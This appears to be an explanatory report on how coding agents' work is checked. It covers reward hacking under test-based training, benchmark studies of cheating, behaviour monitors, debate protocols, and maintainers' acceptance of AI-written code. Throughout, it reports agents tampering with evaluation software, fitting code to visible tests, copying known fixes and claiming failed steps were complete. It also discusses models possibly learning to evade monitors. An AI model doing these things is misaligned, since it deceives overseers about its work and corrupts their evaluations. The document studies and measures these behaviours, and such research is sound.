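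A proof checker such as Lean doesn't share a language model's errors, so it will reject an invalid step even if every available model accepts it. Neither method removes a shared misreading of the task, such as the one that let the refund test pass.

Kumar and colleagues used programs instead of AI judges to score the revised answers in their experiments on feedback. If an AI judge had scored the revisions and made the same errors as the judge that gave the feedback, a revision could have gotten a higher score by satisfying a mistaken complaint.

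## What happens when a checker becomes a training target

A checker's mistakes do more harm when a developer uses its scores to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train coding agents, a model attempts each task many times and a checker scores the attempts. Training then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Since training uses only the scores, it reinforces both correct work and work that passes because of a gap in the checker. Satisfying a checker used as a training or scoring signal without doing the intended task is called *reward hacking*.

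As an invented example, suppose a model attempts 100 tasks before training and again afterwards, and 60 attempts pass the tests each time.

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and passes | 57 | 42 |
| Exploits a gap, and passes | 3 | 18 |
| Fails | 40 | 40 |
| Share of passes that are correct | 95% | 70% |

The tests and the pass rate have not changed, but a pass is now much weaker evidence that the work is correct. To get back to 95%, a second check would have to catch about 88% of the exploits without rejecting any correct work.

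Exploits spread when they pass more reliably than honest attempts. In a simple model, each round of training changes the frequency of each kind of attempt in proportion to its pass rate. Suppose 1% of attempts are exploits at first, exploits pass 95% of the time, and honest attempts pass half the time. After n rounds,

$$\frac{\text{exploits}}{\text{honest attempts}} = \frac{1}{99}\left(\frac{0.95}{0.5}\right)^n$$

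After seven rounds, 47% of attempts are exploits. If honest attempts pass 90% of the time instead, the share is only about 1.5%. In this model, the share of exploits grows most on tasks that the generator can't yet do reliably, which usually include the longest ones.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of how training affects reward hacking. In one, reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. In the other, cheating in 1% of the examples a model first learned from was enough to cause severe reward hacking in later reinforcement learning.

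### Training checks, visible checks and held-back checks

A pass is weaker evidence of correct work the more the model could adapt to the checker. Training against a checker changes the model, which may then exploit the same kind of gap on new tasks, even if it can't see their tests. An agent that can run the checker while it works can keep revising until everything passes, though this doesn't change the underlying model.

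A held-back checker runs only after the agent has finished, and nobody has trained the model on its scores. Passing it is much better evidence that the work is correct than passing a checker used in training, as long as its scores don't influence later work. If a team sends the failures back to the agent, or keeps the highest-scoring of 50 versions, it has started to optimize against the held-back checker too.

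Selecting results by score can favour exploits even without training. Zhao and colleagues ran a search program that repeatedly prompted an agent for new versions of a C compiler and kept the one that passed the most visible tests. One version, a genuine compiler, passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-back ones. The program instead kept a version that had stored the answers to the visible tests and passed 97% of them, but none of the held-back ones.

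### The Qwen Team's experiments

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team trained coding models with test results as the reward. The tasks came from real changes on GitHub, so each already had a correct fix. The team had removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it, but the model still tried shortcuts. The table shows how often each kind appeared in runs on the training tasks. The pass rate across all runs was 60.0%.

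| Kind of shortcut | Share of runs | Pass rate of those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluation | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix outside the project | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
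| Tampering with the test oracle | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Only the runs that looked for an existing fix passed more often than average. The Qwen Team takes this as a sign that its precautions had made the other shortcuts less useful. But the model may have tried those shortcuts mostly on tasks it was already failing, which would lower the pass rates of those runs even if the shortcuts sometimes worked.

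The team responded with a quality judge and a behaviour monitor. The quality judge is an AI agent that looks for tasks whose descriptions are unclear or whose tests don't match the description, so the team can leave them out of training. Its best configuration had a precision of 76% and a recall of 87% against human labels when judging whether the tests matched. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

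The behaviour monitor records the commands a model runs, the files it opens and edits, and its network use. It compares these records with a list of suspicious patterns, and a match reduces the reward. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer checks a sample of runs for new shortcuts, and the team adds recurring ones to the list.

The next table compares training with and without the monitor. A *hacked* pass is one that triggered the monitor, and all other passes are *clean*. All figures are shares of attempts, and the last column is the sum of the other two.

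| Benchmark | Clean passes | Hacked passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |

On average, hacked passes fell from 28.57% without the monitor in training to 0.56% with it, and clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The paper's introduction credits the quality judge and the monitor together, but this comparison varies only the monitor. The overall pass rate fell on all three benchmarks, so a team choosing between the two models by ordinary test results would have picked the one trained without the monitor, which hacked about 42% of its passes.

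The monitor that influenced the training also determined which passes counted as clean. A model trained this way might stop using shortcuts or switch to ones that aren't on the list. Unlisted shortcuts seem unlikely to explain the whole 20-percentage-point gain, since the reviewer kept looking for new ones, but only an independent check of the clean passes could settle this.

A model can hack a checker and still submit a correct patch. If it copies the official fix, for example, its code is probably correct, but the pass is weak evidence of how the model would do on a problem that nobody has solved.

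### Whether every fixed reward stops working

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models become more capable, so checkers must evolve together with generators. Its training curves partly support this. Without the monitor, the share of clean passes dropped sharply late in training, while the ordinary pass rate could stay high. Similarly, when AI judges scored web pages from their code and screenshots, models learned to raise their scores by writing longer code.

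These results show only that tests alone, and judges that never operate the page, were poor rewards for certain Qwen models on certain tasks. They don't show that a monitor has to keep changing, because the team compared its updated monitor with no monitor rather than with one whose list stayed fixed. For web pages, the team avoided the problem of longer code by using a judge that operates each page in a browser and scores what happens. A better-designed checker may sometimes remove the need for constant updates.

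Rice's theorem, which the paper also cites, doesn't imply that an imperfect checker gets worse as generators improve. A proof checker is a counterexample to the general claim, at least when the specification is complete, because a valid proof stays valid however capable its author is. The claim is much more plausible for tests, AI judges and incomplete specifications, which have gaps that a more capable model can find.

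### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

Exploits can also distort the time horizon, because METR measures it with automatic checkers. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy the task forbids. The model's estimated 50% horizon depends heavily on how METR scores those runs.

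| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting the runs as failures may be too harsh, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Leaving them out removes all the data on several informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. A manager who trusted the automatic scores might delegate tasks more than 20 times as long as METR's usual method would suggest.

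The report doesn't show that training caused the cheating, and METR notes that prompts and task wording can also affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

### How often agents exploit tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests for existing coding tasks to contradict the written descriptions. It told agents to follow the description and to stop if the tests were wrong, so any pass counted as cheating. On SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected answer was wrong and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On short contest-style problems with one wrong expected answer, it cheated only 2.9% of the time.

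Reward hacking is much less common when an honest solution can pass. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial agents 145 hard but clearly specified problems and found reward hacking in 0.7% to 2.1% of attempts. Each agent also hacked two to four of nine other problems, where the tests rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. This is another reason to worry about the narrow tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench. If a test rejects correct work, only an exploit or a lucky guess can earn the reward, so training on that test teaches the model to exploit.

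*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant exploit rates for long tasks. It tested agents on 20 projects that would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. Agents attempted an exploit in 13.8% of 1,300 runs and submitted one in 10.2%. The rates differed greatly between models, with GPT-5.5 submitting exploits in 26% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%.

Zhao and colleagues studied how the problem changes with program size. Each of their 30 tasks has visible tests that check features separately and held-back tests that check them in combination, which the task description also requires to work. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between the two pass rates, measured at the 90th percentile of runs, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Deliberate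 exploits were rare, and most failures came from features that worked separately but failed together. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but most of these failures are closer to the result of ordinary incomplete test coverage.

The evidence is mixed on whether better models exploit tests more. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps for stronger models. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Zhong and colleagues also found more cheating on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones, so the link between difficulty and cheating in the simple model above may not hold for agents at work.

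### What the countermeasures cost to maintain

Hiding tests from agents helps against many exploits. When Zhong and colleagues did this, cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also did worse on the original tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored honest performance but still allowed some cheating. A team can show an agent some tests and hide others, but someone has to write both sets. The hidden tests also need to differ enough from the visible ones. When Gabor and colleagues held back a random share of each problem's tests, three flawed solutions from Claude Code still passed them all.

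Held-back tests lose their value as their results influence training, so a developer has to keep replacing them. If writing a new set takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do the task, each replacement takes 1.6 hours for a 16-hour task and 16 hours for a 160-hour one. A customer with a one-off job needs to write the tests only once, but the writing time still grows with the length of the job.

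Moving more tests into the visible set does not reliably narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on a compiler task.

Monitoring requires people to update the monitor and investigate what it flags. Spending 15 minutes on each run in which Desai and colleagues found an attempted exploit would take a person about 45 hours. Monitors also miss more cheating on complex work. The AI monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested detected 86–89% of cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks.

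A monitor that affects the reward becomes a training target. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against its models' written reasoning, because such training could teach models to conceal their intentions. METR also says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. The Qwen monitor penalizes actions instead of reasoning, but the fall in hacked passes to 0.56% could also mean that the model learned to evade detection.

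Several defences together may work better. In *SWE-Marathon*, none of the 132 submitted exploits earned a passing score. Before accepting a task, the researchers had an AI agent search for ways to cheat, and people reviewed the task and its trial runs. Further checks for forbidden shortcuts took place during and after each run. The result covers only exploits that left traces, so Desai and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. Building the defences also took a lot of work for only 20 tasks, and a full evaluation costs tens of thousands of dollars.

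Letting an agent stop and ask for help needs much less maintenance. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Each request also takes a person's time, and longer tasks probably produce more requests.

A proof checker needs little upkeep because the rules of logic don't change. But training on accepted proofs would reward a model for exploiting any omission from the specification, so people would have to keep looking for missing requirements.

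A company can spread the cost of maintaining a monitor or a proof checker over thousands of tasks, but not the cost of held-back tests or a specification written for a single task.

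## Splitting long tasks into steps that can be checked separately

AI reviewers find a smaller share of the bugs in large changes than in small ones, so an obvious way to handle a long task is to split it. A planner divides the work into n steps, each with a clear *interface* (a statement of what the step receives and what it must pass on), and a checker examines each step before the next one starts. Each check stays small, and total checking grows only in proportion to n. A person might then read just the top level of the plan or a random sample of the steps.

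Reading only the top level of a plan saves a lot of time. Suppose a planner splits every job into ten parts until each part takes an hour. A 100-hour task needs 11 splits and a 1,000-hour task needs 111. If each split takes ten minutes to read, reading the whole plan takes about 1.8 hours for the first task and 18.5 hours for the second. Reading only the first split takes ten minutes for either task, but automatic checkers then have to catch any mistake in the other splits.

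### How errors add up

If each step is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, all 1,000 steps of a task are right with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Now suppose a checker detects a share d of the wrong steps, never rejects a right one, and sends each rejected step back for another attempt. With an error rate of f per attempt, the chance that all n steps end up right is approximately

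$$P \approx \left[1 - (1-d)f\right]^n$$

| Steps | No checking | Checker detects 90% | Checker detects 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 37% | 90% |

Checking each step lets tasks grow longer before they start to fail, but splitting a task doesn't lower the share of errors a checker must catch when the task is long. Splitting helps if small steps are so much easier to check that a checker can catch that share.

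Retrying rejected steps adds little work. If the checker wrongly rejected 5% of correct steps, the generator would make about 53 extra attempts per 1,000 steps. But a generator that has misread a step may make the same mistake on every attempt.

Random sampling works well only when bad steps are common. If 1% of the steps are bad, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, even in a very long task. If only one step in 10,000 is bad, the same sample has a 3% chance of including it.

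### A million steps without an error

The strongest evidence for splitting comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The paper's system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made every one correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small, inexpensive model.

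Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt gave the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeated the call until one answer had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning.

If the model is right with probability p, its errors are independent and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins by a margin of k votes with probability

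$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With p = 0.999, a two-vote margin gives about a 35% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and a three-vote margin gives 99.9%. A four-vote margin would be enough for a billion moves. The required margin grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total computation grows as s ln s, slightly faster than the number of steps. But if each call covers many moves, the computation grows exponentially with the number of moves per call, because each added move lowers the chance of getting the whole sequence right.

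The voting worked because the model rarely repeated an error. In two trial runs on 10,000 sampled moves, no move was wrong both times. Voting would have helped much less if the model had often repeated its errors. There were signs of this problem on a few moves, which had unusually high error rates, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

MAKER would need no more human work for longer versions of the puzzle, since the same strategy and prompt work for any even number of disks. But few tasks are this convenient. The researchers supplied a strategy known to work, the disks' positions contained everything the next step needed, and a program could compare two answers exactly. In software, two correct versions of a function may look completely different, so counting identical answers doesn't work. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested whether models can carry out a plan, not whether models can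 devise one. They leave open whether there are important problems that can't be split this finely. They also report promising early results on multiplying large numbers with a version in which agents choose the splits and vote on them.

### Models that score unfinished work

When answers can't be compared exactly, another model can score each step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a *process reward model* as one that estimates the probability that a step is correct, given the problem and the steps so far. Such models have worked well in mathematics. They are attractive for training agents because a single score at the end of a long run gives little information about which steps were good. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, notes that this final signal becomes sparser and noisier per step as runs get longer. The textbook also warns that scoring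 steps creates a new opportunity for reward hacking, since the model being trained may learn to write steps that merely look right.

Reliable step scores to learn from are hard to get. A common method is to restart the agent from a given step several times and count how often it eventually succeeds. With eight restarts per step, scoring 100 steps takes 800 more runs. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calls this method unreliable, and infeasible for complex long tasks.

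*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts whether an unfinished coding run will pass its final tests. A language model compares several unfinished runs on the same task, writes criteria for that task and stage, and scores each run. With the open model Nemotron 3 Ultra on SWE-bench Verified, choosing one of eight finished runs at random solved 58.6% of tasks, while choosing a successful run whenever there was one would have solved 76.2%. Repeatedly extending the most promising unfinished runs solved 67.6%, which is about half of the possible gain over random choice.

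A critic trained on earlier agents' runs did much worse. The runs it selected solved 57.8% to 60.4% of tasks, about the same as random choice. A critic may therefore need retraining whenever a new agent comes out.

The scores are also far too inaccurate to use for deciding whether to accept a piece of work. In a training experiment, Yao and colleagues compared pairs of runs with different final test results. The scores favoured the better run in 60.9% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Training on these scores still worked slightly better than training on the final tests (51.6% of tasks solved, compared with 49.7%), so a weak signal can be useful for training.

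### Settling a dispute by checking one step

*Factored cognition* is the idea that people can answer a large question by splitting it into small ones that each need little context. AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, aims to do this without anyone having to judge every small question. Two AI systems argue about an answer and narrow their disagreement until a person can settle it.

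*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large code change, and a second system claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. When the first traces the calculation, the second disputes a single call to a library. The first then cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system uses a different version. The judge only has to look up the version number.

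Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that the number of human judgments needed in such a debate can stay constant as the computation gets longer. In one of their protocols, the first debater writes out every step of the computation, the second names a step that it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The debaters' work grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. An honest debater wins no matter how much computing power its opponent has.

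The proof relies on strong assumptions. There must be a written argument that people could check in full if they had enough time. The debaters must predict human judgments accurately, and those judgments must be reliable. If people's answers vary, small changes in the probability of each answer must not affect the result too much. The number of human judgments is then constant, but with the constants in the published protocol, even a computation with low sensitivity (K = 1 in the paper's notation) requires roughly 20 million judgments of the disputed step. The theorem shows how human effort scales, but nobody could run the protocol as written.

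People judge the debates only while the two systems are being trained. Afterwards, a user trusts the first system's answer if the second raises no objection, so checking each task takes no human time. The user depends entirely on the second system to find faults.

An honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime. It divides all smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime, but if it is the product of two large primes, no known method can find the factors in a reasonable time. The honest debater therefore can't tell which range to dispute. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

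Prover-estimator debate reduces this problem by changing what the second debater does. The first debater, the *prover*, splits its claim into parts, and the *estimator* gives a probability that each part is true. The prover earns a reward only by identifying a probability that is too high or too low. If neither side can locate the flaw, the estimator can spread its doubt over all the parts, and the prover has no clear error to exploit. The researchers prove that an estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can limit what a dishonest prover gains on average. (An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which they have corrected.)

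An honest prover can win only if it can answer every part of its argument and the argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities can't greatly change the conclusion. An argument that rests on a clear majority of many studies is stable. A program that needs all 100 of its parts to work is unstable, because if each part has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two ever fail together, the program is certain to fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest supporting code with overlapping tests, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any single test.

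Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that the two debaters may not be equally capable and that both may be untruthful. They prove that a judge can check a single untrusted system with few human judgments if the computation's result would stay the same when a small share ε of the judgments it relies on were wrong. In one version, the number of judgments the judge needs is proportional to 1/ε, however long the computation is. They also cite a proof that no such method works for every computation. If one wrong judgment can change the result, the judge has to check them all, which is also why random sampling fails when only one step is bad.

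### Two correct modules that fail together

These proofs cover tasks that are right whenever all of their steps are right. In software, every step can meet its specification and the whole can still be wrong. Suppose an online shop takes 20 off any order of 100 or more, and refunds the price of any item that a customer returns. One agent writes the checkout and another writes the refunds:

```python
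def checkout_total(prices):
    total = sum(prices)
    return total - 20 if total >= 100 else total

def refund(price):
    return price
```

Each function meets its specification, and the functions use the same price format. But a customer who wants an item that costs 20 can add one that costs 80, pay 80 for both, then return the more expensive item for a refund of 80 and keep the other for free.

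A debater could not point to a wrong step, because the fault is in how the task was split: neither agent was given a rule for returns from discounted orders. A check on the whole shop could require that what a customer has paid, minus refunds, equals the checkout total for the items they kept. Here the customer has paid a net 0 and should have paid 20. A property-based test or an attempted formal proof would expose the fault, but only once someone had thought of that requirement.

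The work of checking every pair of modules grows quadratically with the number of modules, from 45 pairs for 10 modules to 4,950 for 100. Most pairs never affect each other, and good interfaces keep them independent, but someone has to work out which pairs interact. Conflicts between features caused most of the failures on the held-back tests in *SpecBench*.

Security often depends on the whole system too. A function that can look up any order is safe if either it or the page that calls it checks who is asking. If two agents write the function and the page separately, each may assume that the other's code makes the check. Step-scoring models may not look for such gaps. Of the 1,891 scoring criteria that Yao and colleagues analysed, only 0.3% concerned risks outside the program's functions, a category that would presumably include security.

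Some early choices are correct at the time but require a lot of rework later. The programming language Lua had a single number type up to version 5.2, and version 5.3 added a separate type for integers. An interpreter that stores every number as a floating-point value could pass every test for the earlier versions and then need changes throughout its code to support 5.3. A checker for the first step would accept that design because it is correct for the earlier versions.

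### Agents that build on their own code

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, November 2026) presents a benchmark that tests how agents handle the consequences of their own earlier work. It contains 69 programming tasks of 5 to 15 steps each, for a total of 574 steps. Each step is a substantial request, such as upgrading a Lua interpreter to the next version of the language, and has a time limit of two to four hours. The agent starts each step from the code it left after the previous one, and hidden checks then grade the result. A run solves a task only if it passes every step.

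Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of its steps but solving the whole task in only 18.5% of runs. Across all nine models tested, 38 of the 69 tasks remained unsolved. The table shows how results changed during a task.

| Measure | First fifth of the steps | Last fifth of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 has passed every step so far | 54.7% | 19.2% |
| Average of all models: passed every step so far | 34.9% | 9.0% |
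| Average of all models: passed the current step | 40.7% | 27.8% |

Agents were much more likely to fail a step if they had failed the one before it. Across all models, they passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a pass and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. If Claude Opus 5.5 had passed each step independently with a probability of 56.8%, it would have completed only about 1% of eight-step tasks.

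Errors in one step may cause some later failures, which repairing each step before moving on might prevent. But an agent that finds one step of a task hard will probably find the next one hard too, and later steps may be more difficult in themselves. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to start agents on later steps from correct code, which Zeng and colleagues leave for future work.

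Results by task type fit the view that independent steps are easier to combine. Models solved 15.0% of tasks in which each step sped up a different part of a library without changing its output, compared with 2.9% of tasks in which each new version of a language or tool could change earlier behaviour. The two types of task also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Agents were poor judges of whether a step was finished. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. Only 12% of failed steps came close to the time limit, so most agents stopped because they believed they had finished or had decided to leave known problems unfixed. One agent swapped two arguments in an email command to match a test it had written, even though the change contradicted the official standard in its workspace.

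Successful runs compared their work with something independent more often than failed runs did. In one run of a task to modernize an old application, GPT-6 Astra upgraded the Guice component without being asked, which changed how the application routed two web requests. Another run made the same upgrade but compared the result with the original application, found the difference and reversed the change.

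Zeng and colleagues chose projects that already had independent material of this kind for every step, such as official test suites, published standards and working older versions. Even so, each step needed its own automatic check, and experienced engineers reviewed every task twice. A team building something new would have to settle the requirements and checks for each step itself, and that work grows with the number of steps.

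## Qualities of software that automatic checks do not express

A project's maintainers may refuse to merge a change even if it passes every test and contains no bug. Suppose the online shop already has a function that decides whether a refund is due, and an agent building a new returns page rewrites the 30-day rule instead of calling that function. The tests pass because customers get the right answers. But when the shop extends its refund period, someone has to find and change both copies.

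Some requirements of this kind go unchecked only because nobody has written the check. A tool can search for duplicated code, and a project rule could require every page to call the existing refund function.

Other requirements depend on judgment. Maintainers care whether code is easy to read and fits the existing design, and whether a change has a sensible scope. For example, they may or may not want a bug fix to include cleanup of the surrounding code. A tool can measure signs of these qualities, such as the length of a function, but a long function is sometimes the clearest way to write something.

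How easy software is to change later also depends on events that haven't happened yet. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent builds a tool for searching Python code and later has to add five more languages. Building Python's rules into every part of the tool is a reasonable shortcut if it will only ever search Python, but a mistake that takes a lot of work to fix if other languages are added, and nobody can tell from the first version alone which will happen.

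Finally, people leave things they want out of their written requests. *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (2025) reports that projects merged 77% of the Copilot agent's pull requests when the written request was high quality and 46% when it was low quality. Part of the difference may be because simple tasks are easier to describe well.

### What maintainers rejected

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would accept AI-written changes that pass tests. METR paid four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 changes, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. Five models, dating from mid-2024 to late 2025, wrote the changes.

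The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written each change, although they may sometimes have guessed. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that had been merged into the projects years earlier, and accepted only 68%. Such decisions therefore vary considerably, even among people who know a project well. To account for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

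After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The baseline is based on only 47 human-written changes, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty.

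Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some changes broke other code or didn't solve the problem, so part of the gap comes from ordinary faults that better tests could catch. Others worked but fell short on quality because they were too verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 had barely more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due only to quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker on it than the Anthropic models.

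METR does not conclude that agents are unable to write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer would revise the change after review, and better prompts might have prevented many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally see. However, METR helped the models by asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

The automatic scores rose about 10 points a year faster than acceptance did, but this is weak evidence that the gap is widening. The difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level, and it shrinks to about 4 points a year, with a very wide margin of error, if the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release.

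### Larger changes

Human solutions to the problems in that study changed about 17 lines on average. An earlier METR study, *Research Update* (2025), used much larger changes, averaging over 500 lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The model's work passed the developers' tests in 38% of attempts, but METR's staff reviewed 15 of the results and judged none ready to merge.

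| Problem | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Finding formatting and type errors takes no judgment, and an agent could find most of them by running the project's own tools. Checking whether documentation is clear is much harder to automate. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make the four passing changes mergeable, about a third of the time the original tasks took. METR calls these estimates very rough.

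Comparing the two studies can't show how acceptance falls with size, because they differ in too many other ways. The earlier one used a single model from early 2025, two projects with unusually strict standards, and reviewers who weren't the projects' maintainers. Unlike the later study, it also counted missing tests as a failure.

### What happens after merging

A maintainer's decision is partly a prediction about how well the code will hold up, so researchers also follow AI-written code after projects merge it. In November, Rahman and colleagues showed that the results depend heavily on how researchers measure survival, the time a line stays unmodified. They ran 88 analyses of 854,139 lines from 215 projects, varying choices such as how to follow a line that moves and whether to compare code only within the same project.

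Developers trust the agent Devin with whole tasks. When the researchers compared code across projects and treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that people or agents modified Devin's code sooner than human code. But lines aren't independent, since one commit can change thousands of them in the same project. When the researchers accounted for this, only three analyses still found that Devin's code was modified sooner, no more than chance would produce. None of the 22 comparisons within projects found a difference.

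For agents that work under closer human supervision, mostly Copilot, the choices affected the size of the difference but almost never its direction. Of 44 analyses, 24 found that the agents' code survived longer than human code, 19 found no difference, and one found that the agents' code was modified sooner.

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that AI-written files received smaller and less frequent changes than human-written ones, but noted that this may be because developers avoid code they don't understand or because some files are hardly used. Agents did only about 17% of the maintenance on files they had created. In Rahman and colleagues' data, people made 87.7% of the commits that modified agents' code.

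### Agents that build on agents' code

An experiment can test more directly how easy code is to change later. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed function bodies from existing projects, had agents write new ones, and kept only the versions that passed the existing tests. An agent then attempted the same further change twice, starting once from the agent-written functions and once from the human originals.

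Starting from agent-written code instead of human code lowered the success rate in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. It raised the rate in three combinations and made no difference in one. Only one of the two attempts succeeded in 454 cases, and in 64% of those it was the one that started from human code. The models may have seen the human code and its real follow-up change during training, which would exaggerate the difference.

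The clearest warning sign in the agent-written code was that it checked inputs or handled errors differently from the human-written code. For example, an agent's function might return an empty value where the human's raised an error. Existing tests missed these differences, but running both versions on generated inputs could reveal many of them. Some of what looks like poor maintainability is therefore untested behaviour. However, an AI judge traced only about a fifth of the failures it examined to such a difference.

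Orlanski and colleagues studied longer sequences. Fifteen models worked on 36 problems of three to eight steps, each time extending their own earlier code. One of the researchers' two quality measures, *erosion*, tracks how far complexity piles up in a few functions. They gave each function f a weight

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f)\times\sqrt{\text{lines in } f}$$

where CC, the *cyclomatic complexity*, counts the independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a CC above 10. The other measure, *verbosity*, is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

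Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 let a program's main function grow from 38 to 240 lines over eight steps, copying nearly the same pair of branches for each of seven options. By comparison, erosion rose in 53% of 473 human-run Python projects, and the agents' code was about twice as eroded and verbose as the code in those projects.

The comparison with people probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers based some of the 137 patterns on habits they had seen in agents' code, and most of the human projects were established programs, whereas the agents were rapidly extending new ones. Telling agents to avoid wasteful code improved their initial code, but in most cases the code still got worse at about the same rate. The instructions also raised costs by about 12% and slightly lowered the share of steps that passed every test.

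### How well automatic scores predict acceptance

Style is the easiest of these qualities to check automatically, and style rules enforce conventions reliably. Complexity measures are also very easy to compute, but none of the four that Patel and colleagues calculated for the rewritten functions in their experiment predicted which attempt at the further change would succeed. Neither Patel and colleagues nor Orlanski and colleagues tested such measures against maintainers' decisions.

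*Needle in the Repo* (2026) tries to turn maintainability into tests. In one of its tasks, 17 of 23 agents wrote an addition function for a single number type, although a more general design could have supported new types without further changes. A test like this works well if the project later needs the change the test's author had in mind, but otherwise it rewards unnecessary generality.

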